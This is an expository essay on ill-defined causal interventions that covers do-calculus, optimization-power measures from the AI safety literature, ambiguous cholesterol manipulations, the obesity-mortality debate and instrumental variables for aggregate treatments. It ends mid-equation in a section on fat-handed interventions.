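# Ill-defined interventions: measuring the influence of a system that cannot be cleanly removed from its world

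## Measuring a system's influence by imagining it gone

In the study of cause and effect, an intervention is a change made to one part of the world from outside. It is ill-defined when its description leaves open exactly what would change. This matters when someone measures a system's influence by comparing the world that contains it with a world that lacks it. An engineer makes this comparison when asking what a thermostat does for a house, as does a historian when asking what a general contributed to a victory. Both rely on a removal counterfactual, a claim about how things would be if the system were absent. The claim is easy to make precise for a thermostat, because someone can unscrew it from the wall and leave the rest of the house in place. Humanity cannot be separated from the Earth so cleanly, nor can a technology from an economy that runs on it. For such systems, it is uncertain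 whether "the world without it" describes any world.

Two bodies of work supply the tools for stating the problem. Causal modelling defines exactly what it means to change one thing and leave the rest alone. A smaller and less formal literature, much of it blog posts by people who work on AI safety, offers ways to quantify the difference between two worlds.

### Changing one variable and leaving the rest alone

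A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each, which states how the variable's causes produce its value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates the idea with a gas grill and seven variables. Three are enough here, if we suppose that somebody has pressed the igniter and put the meat on. Gas level and Flame each run from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and Meat runs from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done):

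- Gas level = 0
- Flame = Gas level
- Meat = Flame

The equals signs have a direction, with the effect on the left and its cause on the right. The flame therefore depends on the gas, but not the other way around. If the gas is off, there is no flame and the meat stays raw.

The operation do(X = x) sets a variable from outside by replacing its equation and leaving all the others as they were. For example, do(Flame = 3) replaces the second equation with "Flame = 3". Solving the equations again gives well-done meat and a gas level that is still 0. The Encyclopedia suggests a physical equivalent, in which someone pours kerosene into the grill and lights it with a match. A passer-by who saw only the high flame would conclude that the gas was on. The person who lit the kerosene knows that the flame no longer depends on the gas, so changing the flame affects the meat but not the gas level.

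An intervention is surgical when it acts on its target alone and affects anything else only through that target. The kerosene intervention is surgical if it affects the meat only through the flame. If the fuel also soaks into the steak, the experiment no longer isolates the flame's effect. *On the Interpretation of do(x)* (Pearl, 2019) describes the operation as a "minimally invasive intervention" that leaves every other relationship in the model unaltered. Pearl's ideal intervention has no side effect on the outcome and fixes its target with certainty, whereas a real treatment might only nudge it.

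An intervention can make sense even if nobody can perform it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that an intervention in this sense is a causal process that comes from outside the system in the appropriate way, and that it has no essential connection with human action. The coin flip that decides who gets the drug in a clinical trial is such a process. The philosopher David Lewis was content to imagine a minor miracle. This answers one easy objection to removal counterfactuals, that no one could take humanity off the planet. Pearl goes further and argues that do(x) has a definite mathematical value, and useful content, even for variables that no experimenter controls directly, such as cholesterol level.

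Pearl limits the mathematical claim, however, to variables that are part of a causal model. A removal counterfactual therefore needs a model in which the system's presence is a variable that can be set to 0 while the other equations stay in force. Every model also leaves out many factors. The grill equations take oxygen for granted, and the Encyclopedia notes that modellers assume such unlisted factors are fixed at values that make the equations appropriate. The equations can be used to work out what happens when the gas is shut off. But if the air were removed, they would no longer apply, and solving them would give a figure with no bearing on any grill.

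### Counting bits of optimization

Causal models give a way to get from the actual world to an altered one, but measuring influence also requires a scale for comparing the two. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, built such a scale using the example of a Toyota Corolla. The car consists of something like 10^29 atoms, and only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange that many atoms would make a vehicle, let alone one as good as a Corolla. Yudkowsky's idea was to measure the process that produced the car by how small a target it hit among all the possible arrangements.

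The recipe in Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) needs an ordering of the possible outcomes from worst to best and a probability for each outcome "in the absence of optimization". Take the outcome that actually occurred, and add up the probabilities of all outcomes that rank at least as high. Then take minus the logarithm, base 2:

Optimization power = −log₂ (default probability of doing at least this well)

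The result is in bits, and each additional bit halves the probability. If there are eight equally likely outcomes and the second best occurs, the probability of doing at least that well is 2/8, which gives 2 bits. Twenty bits correspond to a probability of about one in a million. The measure uses the probability of doing "at least this well" because any particular arrangement of 10^29 atoms, even a heap of scrap, is extremely improbable. A measure based on the probability of the exact outcome would give the scrap heap as high a score as the car.

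The number of bits measures results but not effort. One reader of *Optimization* pointed out that if nobody counts the time or the number of attempts, the best method is usually to try every possibility. Yudkowsky had already suggested dividing the bits by the resources used, since he regards intelligence as efficient optimization. He also conceded that for most real problems no one will be able to calculate the bits exactly, and he offered the formula as an ideal for practical measures to approximate. This is fine as long as there is a correct figure to approximate, but there is none if the default probability has no definite value.

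The formula uses the default distribution, which gives the probabilities of outcomes when the system under study is not acting. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) explicitly assume such a distribution. They allow it to represent one's beliefs about the outcome if nobody acts, one's beliefs about the outcome if the agent takes some default action, or even one's beliefs before the agent acts.

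### A robot in an untidy room

Matt MacDermott's own example is a robot that tidies a room. The room can be either tidy or untidy, and tidy is better. The robot's builder puts the probability that the room would be tidy without the robot at 1/2048. The builder lets the robot in, and the room ends up tidy. The default probability of an outcome at least that good was 1/2048, so the robot scores 11 bits.

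If the same robot picks up the same clothes for an owner who would otherwise have tidied the room half the time, it scores −log₂(1/2), which is 1 bit. If she would certainly have tidied, it scores 0. A measure of influence ought to depend on what would have happened anyway, and a robot that saves its owner a chore she would have done herself has made less difference to the state of the room. But this means much of the score comes from the imagined world without the robot. An observer who watched the robot all day and knew nothing about the owner could not say whether it deserved 11 bits or 1.

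Readers objected that such a number seems to describe the observer's beliefs more than the robot. MacDermott replied that the 11 bits measure a difference between the actual world and a counterfactual one, and do not come from uncertainty about what the robot does. MacDermott added that anyone who dislikes talk of imagined worlds can instead run a controlled experiment, setting up the same untidy room twice and recording what happens with the robot and without it. In the notation of causal models, the experiment estimates the probability that the room is tidy under do(Robot = 0), which is the default the formula needs. The reply seems right for the room, because somebody can set a room up twice and because leaving the robot out is close to a surgical intervention, since the furniture, the owner and the dirty clothes stay as they were.

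The default can also be read as the room before the robot starts. This reading is safer in that it needs no imagined world, but it answers a different question. The room was untidy this morning, so the robot gets credit for the whole change by evening, including the half that the owner would have brought about anyway. A before-and-after comparison gives the same result as a removal counterfactual only when nothing else would have changed the outcome in the meantime.

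A second ambiguity is less troubling. As Yudkowsky words it, the measure is how surprising the outcome would be if there were no optimization processes around at all, and the owner is an optimization process too. Her tidying should therefore not count in the default, and the robot keeps its 11 bits even in the house where she would have done half the work. One could measure what the robot adds to the household or what all the tidying in the household adds beyond chance. Both have clear answers, so anyone measuring influence only has to specify which they mean. Humanity or a technology poses a different problem, because it is doubtful whether "without the system" fixes the default for either measurement.

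### Later measures and the same input

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes, not how far apart they are, so it can give a higher score to an action with a lower expected value. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and are worth 0, 3 and 4 to somebody. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected value of 3 and scores about 0.58 bits. An action that flips a coin between the worst and the best has an expected value of only 2 but scores about 0.79 bits on average. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel therefore looked for a measure based on a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is.

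Their first attempt scored an outcome by the share of the default expected utility, counted upwards from the worst outcome, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of that share. It depends on which outcome is worst, even if that outcome has no chance of occurring. Suppose a room is equally likely by default to be spotless (worth 2), passable (1) or a mess (0). A spotless room scores about 0.58 bits. If we add a burnt-down house, worth −1000 and with probability zero, the spotless room scores about 1.58 bits.

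One approach that MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel reviewed, John Wentworth's, needs no default distribution. It converts a utility function into a probability distribution over outcomes, so that maximizing utility is the same task as making the world easier to describe under that distribution. They found that the extra bits from choosing one action over another then equal the extra expected utility. Multiplying the utility function by ten multiplies the bits by ten, even though the person's preferences stay the same, so the measure has no fixed unit. It also only compares two actions, which somebody still has to specify.

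The two authors then listed conditions that a good measure should satisfy. It should vary continuously with its inputs and ignore changes of scale or zero point in the utility function. It should be zero when expected utility stays at its default level and rise whenever expected utility rises. Its value for a random mixture of two actions should be the average of its values for each. They proved that a measure meets all these conditions only if it is expected utility measured from the default level in some chosen unit. Since they also wanted the measure to reveal something that expected utility does not, they read the theorem as fairly strong evidence that no measure can meet all their requirements. It is not proof, because an ingenious choice of unit might still be informative.

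Scott Garrabrant proposed giving up the condition about averages. His measure starts from disturbance, meaning how far an action moves the probabilities of outcomes from the default, for better or worse. Disturbance is usually calculated as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The optimization an action achieves is the least disturbance that would have produced an expected utility at least as high. An action that greatly disturbs the default for a small gain is therefore credited only with the smallest disturbance that could have achieved that gain.

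It is possible to put numbers on these proposals with the robot. Suppose that it leaves the room tidy 99 times in 100, and that a tidy room is worth 1 and an untidy one 0. (The small failure rate matters, since a robot that never failed would score infinitely many bits on Garrabrant's measure.)

| Measure | Room tidy by default 1 time in 2,048 | Room tidy by default half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's bits, averaged over outcomes | 10.9 bits | 1.0 bits |
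| Gain in expected utility | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Garrabrant's least disturbance | 6.6 bits | 2.3 bits |

The measures disagree about how much the change of household matters, and it is debatable which of them is best. All of them need the default distribution to produce a figure, but none includes a way to find it. One commenter on the 2023 post argued that finding the default is more or less the whole problem. That dispute is part of the question of where a system ends.

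### How an absence can fail to supply the default

So far, the robot has been either in the room or out of it, and we could assign a probability in each case. Removing a system can fail to yield a probability in three ways, all of which occur in a slightly more realistic household. In a household, a sentence or two of further description fixes each failure. For larger systems, we have to check case by case whether any such description exists.

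The first failure is that a system can be absent in several ways. Suppose the owner bought the robot a year ago and has not tidied since. If somebody switches it off this morning, the room will almost certainly be untidy tonight, and the robot's influence is 11 bits. If she had never bought it, she would have kept her old habits and tidied half the time, and its influence is 1 bit. Earlier, the figures of 11 and 1 came from two different households, but here both describe the same household on the same evening, because "without the robot" could mean either kind of absence.

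Removing a system can also change other things directly. If the robot's charging dock also runs the heating timer, unplugging the dock removes both the robot and the heating. The owner might then come home to a cold house and go straight to bed instead of tidying. The experiment with two identical rooms would measure the combined effect of losing the robot and the heating, not the robot's influence alone.

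The last failure is that people may disagree about what the system includes. The robot follows a floor plan that its maker stores on a remote server, and it can run only because the owner clears the cables off the floor every morning. One person may count the plan and the morning routine as part of the robot, while another may count only the machine in the cupboard. When asked to imagine the robot gone, they will imagine removing different things. They can't use the causal model to settle the disagreement, because somebody had to decide what the variable "Robot" covers before writing its equation.

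## Removals that can be carried out in more than one way

The household robot has two scores, 11 bits and 1 bit, because "without the robot" could mean that it broke down this morning or that it was never bought. Cholesterol raises the same problem but is easier to work through, because the details missing from the description are two quantities that a laboratory can measure.

### Lowering total cholesterol by 30

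On a simple account, total cholesterol is the sum of two parts, LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk of heart disease, and HDL cholesterol, which lowers it. A doctor who tells a patient to bring the total down by 30 units has not said what should happen to either part. Suppose, for illustration, that a patient's risk score rises by 2 points for each unit of LDL and falls by 1 point for each unit of HDL. Here are four ways to follow the doctor's instruction:

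| Change in LDL | Change in HDL | Change in total | Change in risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | 0 | −30 | −60 |
| −10 | −20 | −30 | 0 |
| 0 | −30 | −30 | +30 |
| −60 | +30 | −30 | −150 |

Following the same instruction can help the patient, do nothing or cause harm. The effect on risk is certain to lie between −60 and +30 only if neither LDL nor HDL rises, as the last row shows. A drug that cuts LDL steeply and raises HDL can lower the total by 30 and reduce the risk by far more than 60.

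The philosophers Spirtes and Scheines named this problem in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* (2004). A manipulation of a variable is ambiguous when the variable's value doesn't determine the values of the underlying variables that cause the effect. They pointed out that theories of intervention generally assume that if someone sets exactly one variable, how they do it makes no difference, but for total cholesterol it does.

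Their own version of the example uses probabilities. Each kind of cholesterol is either high or low, and the total is medium when exactly one of them is high. The chance of heart disease is 80% if only LDL is high and 10% if only HDL is high. The average across their hypothetical population is about 48%. Setting a person's total cholesterol to medium could therefore put their chance well above or well below average, depending on which kind is high.

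Spirtes and Scheines considered four replies a researcher could give when asked for the effect of setting total cholesterol to medium. The researcher could report both figures, 10% and 80%. With some evidence about how people are likely to change their cholesterol, the researcher could attach probabilities to the two combinations and average. The researcher could also reply "can't tell", or report one of the figures as though it were the only one. Spirtes and Scheines regard this last reply as misleading, and it is what a randomized trial would produce. A trial that used a drug acting on LDL might be faultless, and other teams could replicate it with the same drug, but the data would not show that another drug could reverse the result. Spirtes and Scheines suggest that hidden differences of this kind may explain why some experiments fail to replicate.

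### What a researcher can still infer

Some causal knowledge remains even when an intervention is ambiguous. To find out how much, Spirtes and Scheines imagined a researcher who has never heard of LDL or HDL and who measures total cholesterol, heart disease, an illness caused by HDL and another caused by LDL. With these four variables, there are twelve questions about what setting one would do to another.

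If the researcher assumes that no manipulation is ambiguous, they can answer six of the twelve questions from the data, each with "no effect". Without that assumption, only two of those answers remain, that neither of the two other illnesses affects the other. Of the four answers lost, two were true and two were false. One of the false answers was that changing total cholesterol has no effect on the illness that HDL causes, when raising total cholesterol by raising HDL increases the probability of that illness from 20% to 90%.

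An ambiguous intervention can still have a determinate effect, meaning that every way of carrying it out gives the same result. In a second version of the example, the chance of heart disease is 30% whenever exactly one kind of cholesterol is high, whichever it is. Setting the total to medium is as ambiguous as before, but its effect on heart disease is determinate, and the researcher can now recover that effect from the data even while allowing for ambiguous manipulations. Its effect on the illness that HDL causes remains indeterminate, so the same intervention can be well-defined for one outcome and ill-defined for another. Similarly, the household spends nothing on charging the robot however it came to be absent, so the robot's effect on that expense is determinate even though its effect on the tidiness of the room is not.

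Such cases are special because the chance of disease has to be the same for both combinations. Standard methods for inferring causes from data assume that such coincidences don't occur, so Spirtes and Scheines had to relax that assumption. They had no general method that was both reliable and informative when manipulations might be ambiguous.

### From a lower value to an absence

A total cholesterol of zero fixes both kinds at zero, because neither can fall below zero. Intermediate totals can be made up of different mixtures of the two. One might therefore expect the problem to disappear when we remove something altogether.

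Most absences can come about in more than one way. "The robot is not in the room" is true if it broke this morning, if a neighbour borrowed it, if the owner replaced it with a better one, or if nobody ever invented it. A statement that something is not so describes a set of states, and somebody has to choose among them. David Lewis faced this choice in his work on causation, which started from the idea that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. To test such a claim, he considered the possible worlds in which the first event does not occur and chose the one most like ours.

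The most similar world without an event may be too similar to show what the event caused. Suppose we want to know whether drinking hemlock killed Socrates. In the nearest world where that exact event does not occur, he might drink a drop less, and he would still die. Lewis (2004) observed in *Causation as Influence* that people instead imagine the event "completely and cleanly excised from history, leaving behind no fragment or approximation of itself".

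This rules out the drop less, but it leaves a gap where the event was. McDonnell, in *The Non-occurrence of Events*, takes up an objection by the philosophers L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, who asked what excision leaves behind. If Suzy breaks a bottle by throwing a ball, and we cut out everything in the region where she threw it, we create a sudden vacuum. That would disturb everything around it, and the throw would then count as a cause of many things it had nothing to do with. McDonnell proposes removing only the features that are essential in the context, so we take away the throwing and leave Suzy, her clothes and the air. Suzy then does whatever departs least from what actually happened.

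The repair seems reasonable, but context has to settle which features are essential, and McDonnell leaves open how it does so. Excision is also difficult to apply to a system, because a system's presence consists of many events. Lewis held history fixed up to the event in question. Excising this morning's start-up of the robot therefore leaves the owner's year of not tidying in place, while excising the purchase removes it. Both excisions are clean, but they give the robot different scores because they start at different dates.

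Lewis himself came to prefer another remedy, which was to consider a range of alterations to the cause, including small ones, and see how the effect varies. In one of his examples, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!" at soldiers who always obey the higher rank. If we remove the major's order, the soldiers still advance because of the sergeant's, so removal shows no influence. But if the major had shouted "Take cover!", they would have taken cover, whereas a different order from the sergeant would have changed nothing. Lewis concluded that only the major's order influences the soldiers. He did not reduce influence to a single number, because it can be greater or smaller in several respects, such as how many alterations make a difference and how large the differences are.

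### Choosing among the options that remain

Causal models have a more exact version of the same difficulty, because do(X = x) needs a single value for X. An instruction such as "make X anything other than x" doesn't specify one. Computer scientist Judea Pearl calls such an action disjunctive, because it amounts to "do this or that or the other". In *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, Pearl (2017) asked whether Lewis's imaging technique could fill the gap.

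Pearl's example begins with a bad meal. A town has three restaurants. A customer who has eaten badly at the first says that they should have told the taxi driver to go to either of the other two. How likely is it that they would have eaten well? Imaging answers in four steps:

1. List every way that things might have gone, with its probability. Each of these possible worlds specifies the driver, the restaurant and the quality of the meal.
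2. Strike out the worlds in which the taxi goes to the first restaurant.
3. Pass the probability of each struck-out world to the surviving worlds that resemble it most. For Pearl, these are the worlds with the same history up to the choice of restaurant, and so with the same kind of driver.
4. If several surviving worlds are equally similar, divide the probability among them in proportion to what they already had.

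Pearl proved that imaging gives the same result as do(X = x) when the instruction names a single value. Ordinary conditioning instead spreads the probability of the excluded worlds over all the remaining ones, whatever their history. Imaging is appealing because the same steps still work when the instruction allows more than one value, as in "either of the other two".

The answer depends heavily on what one knows about the drivers. Suppose that the third restaurant pays 10% of drivers to take everyone there. The other 90% go to the first restaurant eight times in nine and to the second one time in nine. Without any intervention, drivers therefore take 80% of customers to the first restaurant and 10% to each of the others. Someone who knows only these overall percentages will divide the first restaurant's 80% equally, giving the second and third restaurants 50% each. Someone who knows about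 the two kinds of driver will give all of the 80% to the second restaurant, for a total of 90%, because only the unpaid drivers ever went to the first.

To see how much this matters for influence, suppose the chance of a good meal is 90% at the second restaurant and 10% at the third. (These two figures are an addition to Pearl's example.) Someone without information about the drivers would put the chance of a good meal elsewhere at 50%, while someone with it would put the chance at 82%. If the first restaurant had served a good meal, going there would score 1 bit by the first estimate and about 0.3 bits by the second.

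Pearl staged a debate about whether such answers are legitimate. An advocate of causal models objects that imaging assumes the driver picks among the permitted restaurants in the old proportions, when the data don't show how drivers behave once an option disappears. The advocate would instead report an interval from the chance of a good meal at one restaurant to the chance at the other. In our example, this is 10% to 90%, or about 3.3 bits down to 0.15. The defender of imaging replies that people who believe the story about the drivers ought to accept the 90%, and those with no such story cannot do better than an even split.

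Each of them seems partly right. It is rational to use what one knows about drivers, and an even split may be a sensible bet for someone who knows nothing about them. But Pearl's example also shows that the two answers can be far apart even though both fit the same overall percentages. He thinks it is a useful warning that causal models give no answer for disjunctive actions, because it prompts people to ask which action they mean. For removals, this means that a default distribution depends on a model of what would take the system's place, and that a record of how often the alternatives occur today is not enough.

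### Whether obesity shortens life

Epidemiologists have argued for years about the same problem, which has practical consequences in their field. When a health agency attributes a certain number of deaths a year to obesity, it is asserting a removal counterfactual, that those deaths would not have occurred when they did if nobody had been obese. In 2008, Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman argued that claims of this kind have no clear meaning.

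Their argument rests on the consistency assumption. Suppose a woman has a body mass index (BMI, weight divided by the square of height) of 20 and is alive at 80. Under consistency, she would also have been alive at 80 if somebody had assigned her a BMI of 20. Researchers need this assumption to infer what would happen under an intervention from what they observe. Hernán and Taubman objected that in an observational study nobody knows how each person came to have a BMI of 20. Exercise and liposuction might both bring the same person to that BMI but lead to different life expectancies. The two researchers called the outcome under an assigned BMI of 20 "too vague a concept" and concluded that any effect calculated from it is also ill-defined. Researchers should instead ask about the effect of a particular diet or exercise programme.

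The philosopher Alex Broadbent and the epidemiologists Jan Vandenbroucke and Neil Pearce replied in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* (2016) that this would restrict epidemiology too much. High blood pressure, raised cholesterol and carrying a harmful gene variant are states that a person can reach in various ways or cannot change at all. If states cannot be causes, epidemiologists would have to stop studying the causes of disease and study only interventions.

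The statistician Tyler VanderWeele and co-authors answered that an intervention has to be well-defined but need not be humanly feasible. This concession allows imaginary interventions on things that no doctor can change. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) were not satisfied, and asked in *Authors’ Reply to: VanderWeele et al.* what makes an intervention well-defined. VanderWeele later proposed a test in which the state of the universe and the laws of nature must together entail a unique outcome.

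### Pearl's defence of do(obesity)

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, argues that the dispute comes from confusing a state with the means of bringing it about. On his account, do(obesity = x) describes a minimal change by which nature sets a person's obesity to x and leaves everything else as it was, including how the body responds to obesity. The expression does not refer to diet or exercise, and anyone who wants to know the effect of reaching x through dieting can define a separate quantity for that.

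On this view, consistency is a theorem rather than an assumption. In the gas grill example, if the flame is already at 3, replacing its equation with "Flame = 3" and solving again gives the same result for the meat. This follows from how do(X = x) works in any model, so no experiment could violate it. However, an experiment can set X by means that affect the outcome in other ways, and Pearl accepts that researchers must allow for these side effects.

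Pearl also argues that effects of this kind are useful. No law can make everyone stop smoking, but a government can ban cigarette advertising. Researchers still want to know what smoking does to the lungs, because that knowledge carries over to other countries and other policies, while the effect of an advertising ban depends on local habits. He makes a similar point about tyre pressure, which changes only if the tyre's volume, its temperature or the amount of air in it changes. People still readily say that the pressure affects how bumpy the ride is.

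The tyre example works because, to a close approximation, the ride depends on the pressure and not on how the pressure came about, so the effect is determinate in Spirtes and Scheines's sense. The effect of total cholesterol, in their first example, does depend on how the total came about. If a model includes LDL, HDL and their sum, and we replace the equation for the sum with "Total = medium", LDL and HDL stay where they were. Heart disease responds only to them, so it doesn't change, and the model now contains a total that is not the sum of its parts. If we leave LDL and HDL out, do(Total = medium) has a definite value, but whether it predicts anything depends on which drug somebody uses.

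Another of Pearl's arguments has the same problem. He says that if you know obesity has no effect on anything you care about, you should send away a salesman offering a drug that reduces it, whatever other treatments have done. Now suppose the drug lowers total cholesterol instead, and a study of a diet that cuts LDL by 10 and HDL by 20, as in the second row of our table, reports that lowering the total has no effect on risk. A patient who relied on this report would turn away a drug that cuts LDL by 30 and would have lowered their score by 60.

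Pearl partly concedes the point. He grants that BMI is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which a long list of factors would describe better. He also grants that mortality varies with the method of losing weight, and that a partly specified action such as "exercise at least half an hour a day" produces a range of effects. Setting every factor on the long list would make do(obesity = x) unambiguous, but it would also split the original question about BMI into many questions whose answers may differ. Whether BMI is more like tyre pressure or total cholesterol depends on how bodies work, so neither side can settle it by definition.

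### Averaging over the versions of a treatment

In 2013, VanderWeele and Hernán proposed a way to quantify the effect of a vaguely described treatment without making the description more precise. They regard the treatment as a collection of versions, each with its own effect, and define the treatment's effect as an average over the versions. An ambiguous treatment can then have a well-defined effect, which Hernán and Taubman had seemed to deny, but somebody has to specify how common each version is.

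They discuss two ways to do that. A researcher can specify the mix in advance, for example by deciding that half the patients will diet and half will take a drug. For a treatment that is a total of several parts, the researcher can also use the mix that occurs naturally among people who have that total.

In Spirtes and Scheines's imaginary population, 44% of people have medium total cholesterol. This group consists of 32% of the population, who have high LDL alone and a risk of 80%, and 12%, who have high HDL alone and a risk of 10%. Weighting the two risks by this natural mix gives an average of about 61%. The average is well-defined, but no patient faces it, since each patient's risk is either 80% or 10%. It also depends on the sizes of the two groups. If the sizes were swapped, the average would be about 29%, even though everyone's body would respond to LDL and HDL as before.

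### What an estimate for a total measures

Many quantities that social scientists study, such as years of education, calories eaten or a country's GDP, are totals of unlike parts. Researchers often cannot run experiments on these quantities, so they rely on instrumental variables. An instrument shifts the treatment, affects the outcome only through the treatment, and shares no hidden causes with the outcome. A well-known study of schooling and wages used people's quarter of birth as the instrument. The method divides the change in the outcome associated with the instrument by the associated change in the treatment. If being born in a certain quarter is associated with an extra tenth of a year of schooling and 1% higher wages, the estimate is 10% higher wages per year of schooling.

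Tsao, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Aggregation*, asked what this estimate means when the treatment is a total whose parts nobody has measured. They work with linear models, in which each unit of a part adds a fixed amount to the outcome, as in our table. They start from the premise that an effect of the total is undefined until somebody states how an intervention on the total will change the parts. They call this statement an aggregate-constrained component intervention distribution, or ACID. It gives the probability of each combination of parts when someone sets the total to a certain value. In their view, every causal claim about a total assumes an ACID, even if the person making it has never thought about it.

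For the effect to mean what researchers usually take it to mean, the ACID has to satisfy three conditions:

- The intervention cuts every part off from its usual causes, so it is surgical for each part and not only for the total.
- The parts always add up to the chosen total, by the same rule as in the original data.
- Raising the total by one unit has the same expected effect whatever the starting level.

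Tsao and colleagues defend requiring a surgical intervention even on parts that nobody has measured, because hidden factors could otherwise mislead a researcher. Suppose that a researcher "sets" total cholesterol to medium by finding people whose total is already medium. If a hidden factor such as poverty affects both their cholesterol and their hearts, the researcher could find an effect of cholesterol even if cholesterol has none. The natural mix in VanderWeele and Hernán's proposal needs care for the same reason. There is also no natural mix to use if nobody in the population has the value of interest. This is a serious limitation for removals, because a researcher studying a world without a system usually has no such world to observe.

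An ACID defines the effect, but the instrument may measure something else. In the linear case, the instrumental-variable estimate is

(sum over parts of the part's effect on the outcome × the instrument's effect on the part) ÷ (the instrument's effect on the total)

With the risk scores in our table, a gene variant that raises LDL by 1 unit and doesn't change HDL gives an estimate of 2 points of risk per unit of total cholesterol. A variant that raises only HDL gives −1, and one that raises LDL by 1 and HDL by 2 gives 0. All three could be faultless instruments in the same population. Each estimate is correct for the way its variant changes LDL and HDL, but none is the effect of total cholesterol in general.

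Tsao and colleagues identify two main situations in which the estimate equals the effect of an intervention on the total. One is proportional aggregation, the linear counterpart of the tyre, where a unit of the total has the same effect whichever part supplies it. For schooling, this would mean that an extra year of kindergarten raises wages by as much as an extra year of high school, which is hard to believe. The other is an instrument-tuned intervention, which changes the parts in the same proportions as the instrument does. They consider this highly contrived, since a policymaker who doesn't know the parts could match those proportions only by an extraordinary coincidence. The estimate is also right when some parts satisfy one condition and the rest satisfy the other.

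If neither condition holds, the estimate can be wrong by any amount. In one simulation, the total had two parts with effects of 1 and 2 per unit, and the instrument moved both equally, so the estimate was 1.5 in theory. Tsao and colleagues then varied how the intervention divided a one-unit increase between the parts. The true effect ranged from 0 to 4, while the estimate should not have changed, because it depends only on the instrument.

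Data can only partly test the assumption of proportional aggregation. A researcher with two instruments can use the Sargan test, a standard procedure, to check whether they give the same estimate. A difference is evidence against proportional aggregation, but matching estimates prove little because both instruments may move the parts in the same way. In the simulations, the test also rarely detected a violation when one instrument was weak and the researcher demanded strong evidence. Tsao and colleagues advise researchers to state whether a treatment is a total and to defend their assumptions about its parts. If the parts are measurable, estimating their effects separately avoids the problem.

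Similarly, an ACID for removing the robot would give a probability for each way the robot could be absent. Suppose we think "without the robot" is equally likely to mean that it broke down this morning, with a 1 in 2,048 chance of a tidy room, or that it was never bought, with a 1 in 2 chance. The average chance is about 1 in 4, which gives the robot 2 bits. If we instead work out the bits for each version first and then average 11 and 1, we get 6. Averaging the chances first seems more natural, because Yudkowsky's formula takes a default distribution as its input. The answer still depends on the weights: the robot scores about 4.3 bits if we put 90% on the breakdown, and about 1.2 if we put 90% on its never having been bought.

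## Interventions that change more than their target

An intervention is fat-handed when it changes its target and also directly changes something else, as when a thick finger presses two keys at once. Unplugging the robot's charging dock is a fully specified way to remove the robot, but it also switches off the heating, whose timer runs off the same dock.

An intervention can be fat-handed only because the instrument is imprecise, in which case a better one would leave the other variables unchanged. It can also be fat-handed because the target is made up of those other variables, so no instrument could change it without changing them. Removing a large system involves both problems.

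### Woodward's four conditions

The philosopher James Woodward gave an influential definition of an ideal intervention in 2003. It involves a variable X, an outcome Y and a further variable I that someone uses to change X. Suppose that X is a patient's blood pressure, Y is whether the patient has a heart attack, and I is whether they take a certain pill. Taking the pill is an ideal intervention on blood pressure with respect to heart attacks if it meets four conditions:

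1. I causes X. The pill has to change the patient's blood pressure.
2. I acts as a switch for all the other causes of X. While the patient takes the pill, salt and stress no longer affect their blood pressure.
3. Every causal route from I to Y goes through X. The pill affects heart attacks only by way of blood pressure.
4. I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that acts by a route avoiding X. For example, doctors must not give the pill mainly to patients who exercise.

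A fat-handed intervention breaks the third condition. Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2018), in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, point out that this condition is independent of the second. A pill that shifts blood pressure slightly, leaving salt and stress with some influence, fails the second condition but can still be surgical. A pill that fixes everyone's pressure at exactly 120 and also thickens the blood meets the second condition and fails the third. Randomly assigning the pill secures the fourth condition, because the assignment is unrelated to the patients' habits, but it doesn't secure the third, because it doesn't change what the pill does inside the body.

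In the debate about parts and wholes, philosophers usually trace the term to Richard Scheines, who in 2005 used it for an intervention that influences its ultimate effect along two or more causal paths. Woodward's 2008 definition covers interventions that also change variables that affect Y and lie off the intended route. Both definitions depend on which outcome is being studied. A pill that turns the patient's urine orange changes more than its target, but this does not undermine a study of heart attacks, because urine colour has no effect on them.

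### A pill with a side effect

Suppose that each point of blood pressure adds 0.3 percentage points to a patient's chance of a heart attack over ten years. A pill lowers blood pressure by 10 points, which should cut the chance by 3 percentage points. But the pill also raises blood sugar by one unit, and each unit adds 1 percentage point. In a simple additive model,

change in outcome = (effect of target × change in target) + (effect of bystander × change in bystander)

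which gives −3 + 1 = −2. A faultless randomized trial would report a drop of 2 percentage points. This is the correct figure for the pill. A researcher who attributed all of it to blood pressure would conclude that each point of pressure adds 0.2 percentage points, which is a third too low.

A chemist might find a drug that doesn't affect blood sugar, or a doctor could prescribe something else to hold it steady. If neither is possible, a second pill with the same side effect can help. Suppose it also lowers blood pressure by 10 points but raises blood sugar by two units instead of one, and in its trial risk drops by only 1 percentage point instead of 2. The extra unit of sugar then adds 1 percentage point of risk. Without its effect on sugar, the first pill would lower risk by 3 percentage points for 10 points of pressure, which recovers the figure of 0.3. This works only if the effects are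 additive and the researcher knows about every side effect that matters.

A treatment can also change patients' beliefs. People who know they are receiving treatment may start to eat better. Giving the other group a dummy pill makes beliefs the same in both groups, so beliefs cannot explain a difference in outcomes.

In all these cases, the side effect depends on the instrument used to intervene. Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* (2018), gives the example of a huge hammer that stops a moving car and destroys its windscreen. The blow is a common cause of both events, but braking would have stopped the car without breaking the windscreen.

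### When the target consists of the bystanders

Total cholesterol has no equivalent of the brake, since nobody can lower it without lowering LDL, HDL or both. In our earlier illustration, each unit of LDL added 2 points to the risk score and each unit of HDL took away 1. Suppose somebody claims that the total has an effect of its own on top of these. Write t for the effect of the total, a for the separate effect of LDL and b for that of HDL. Then

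risk = t × (LDL + HDL) + a × LDL + b × HDL = (t + a) × LDL + (t + b) × HDL

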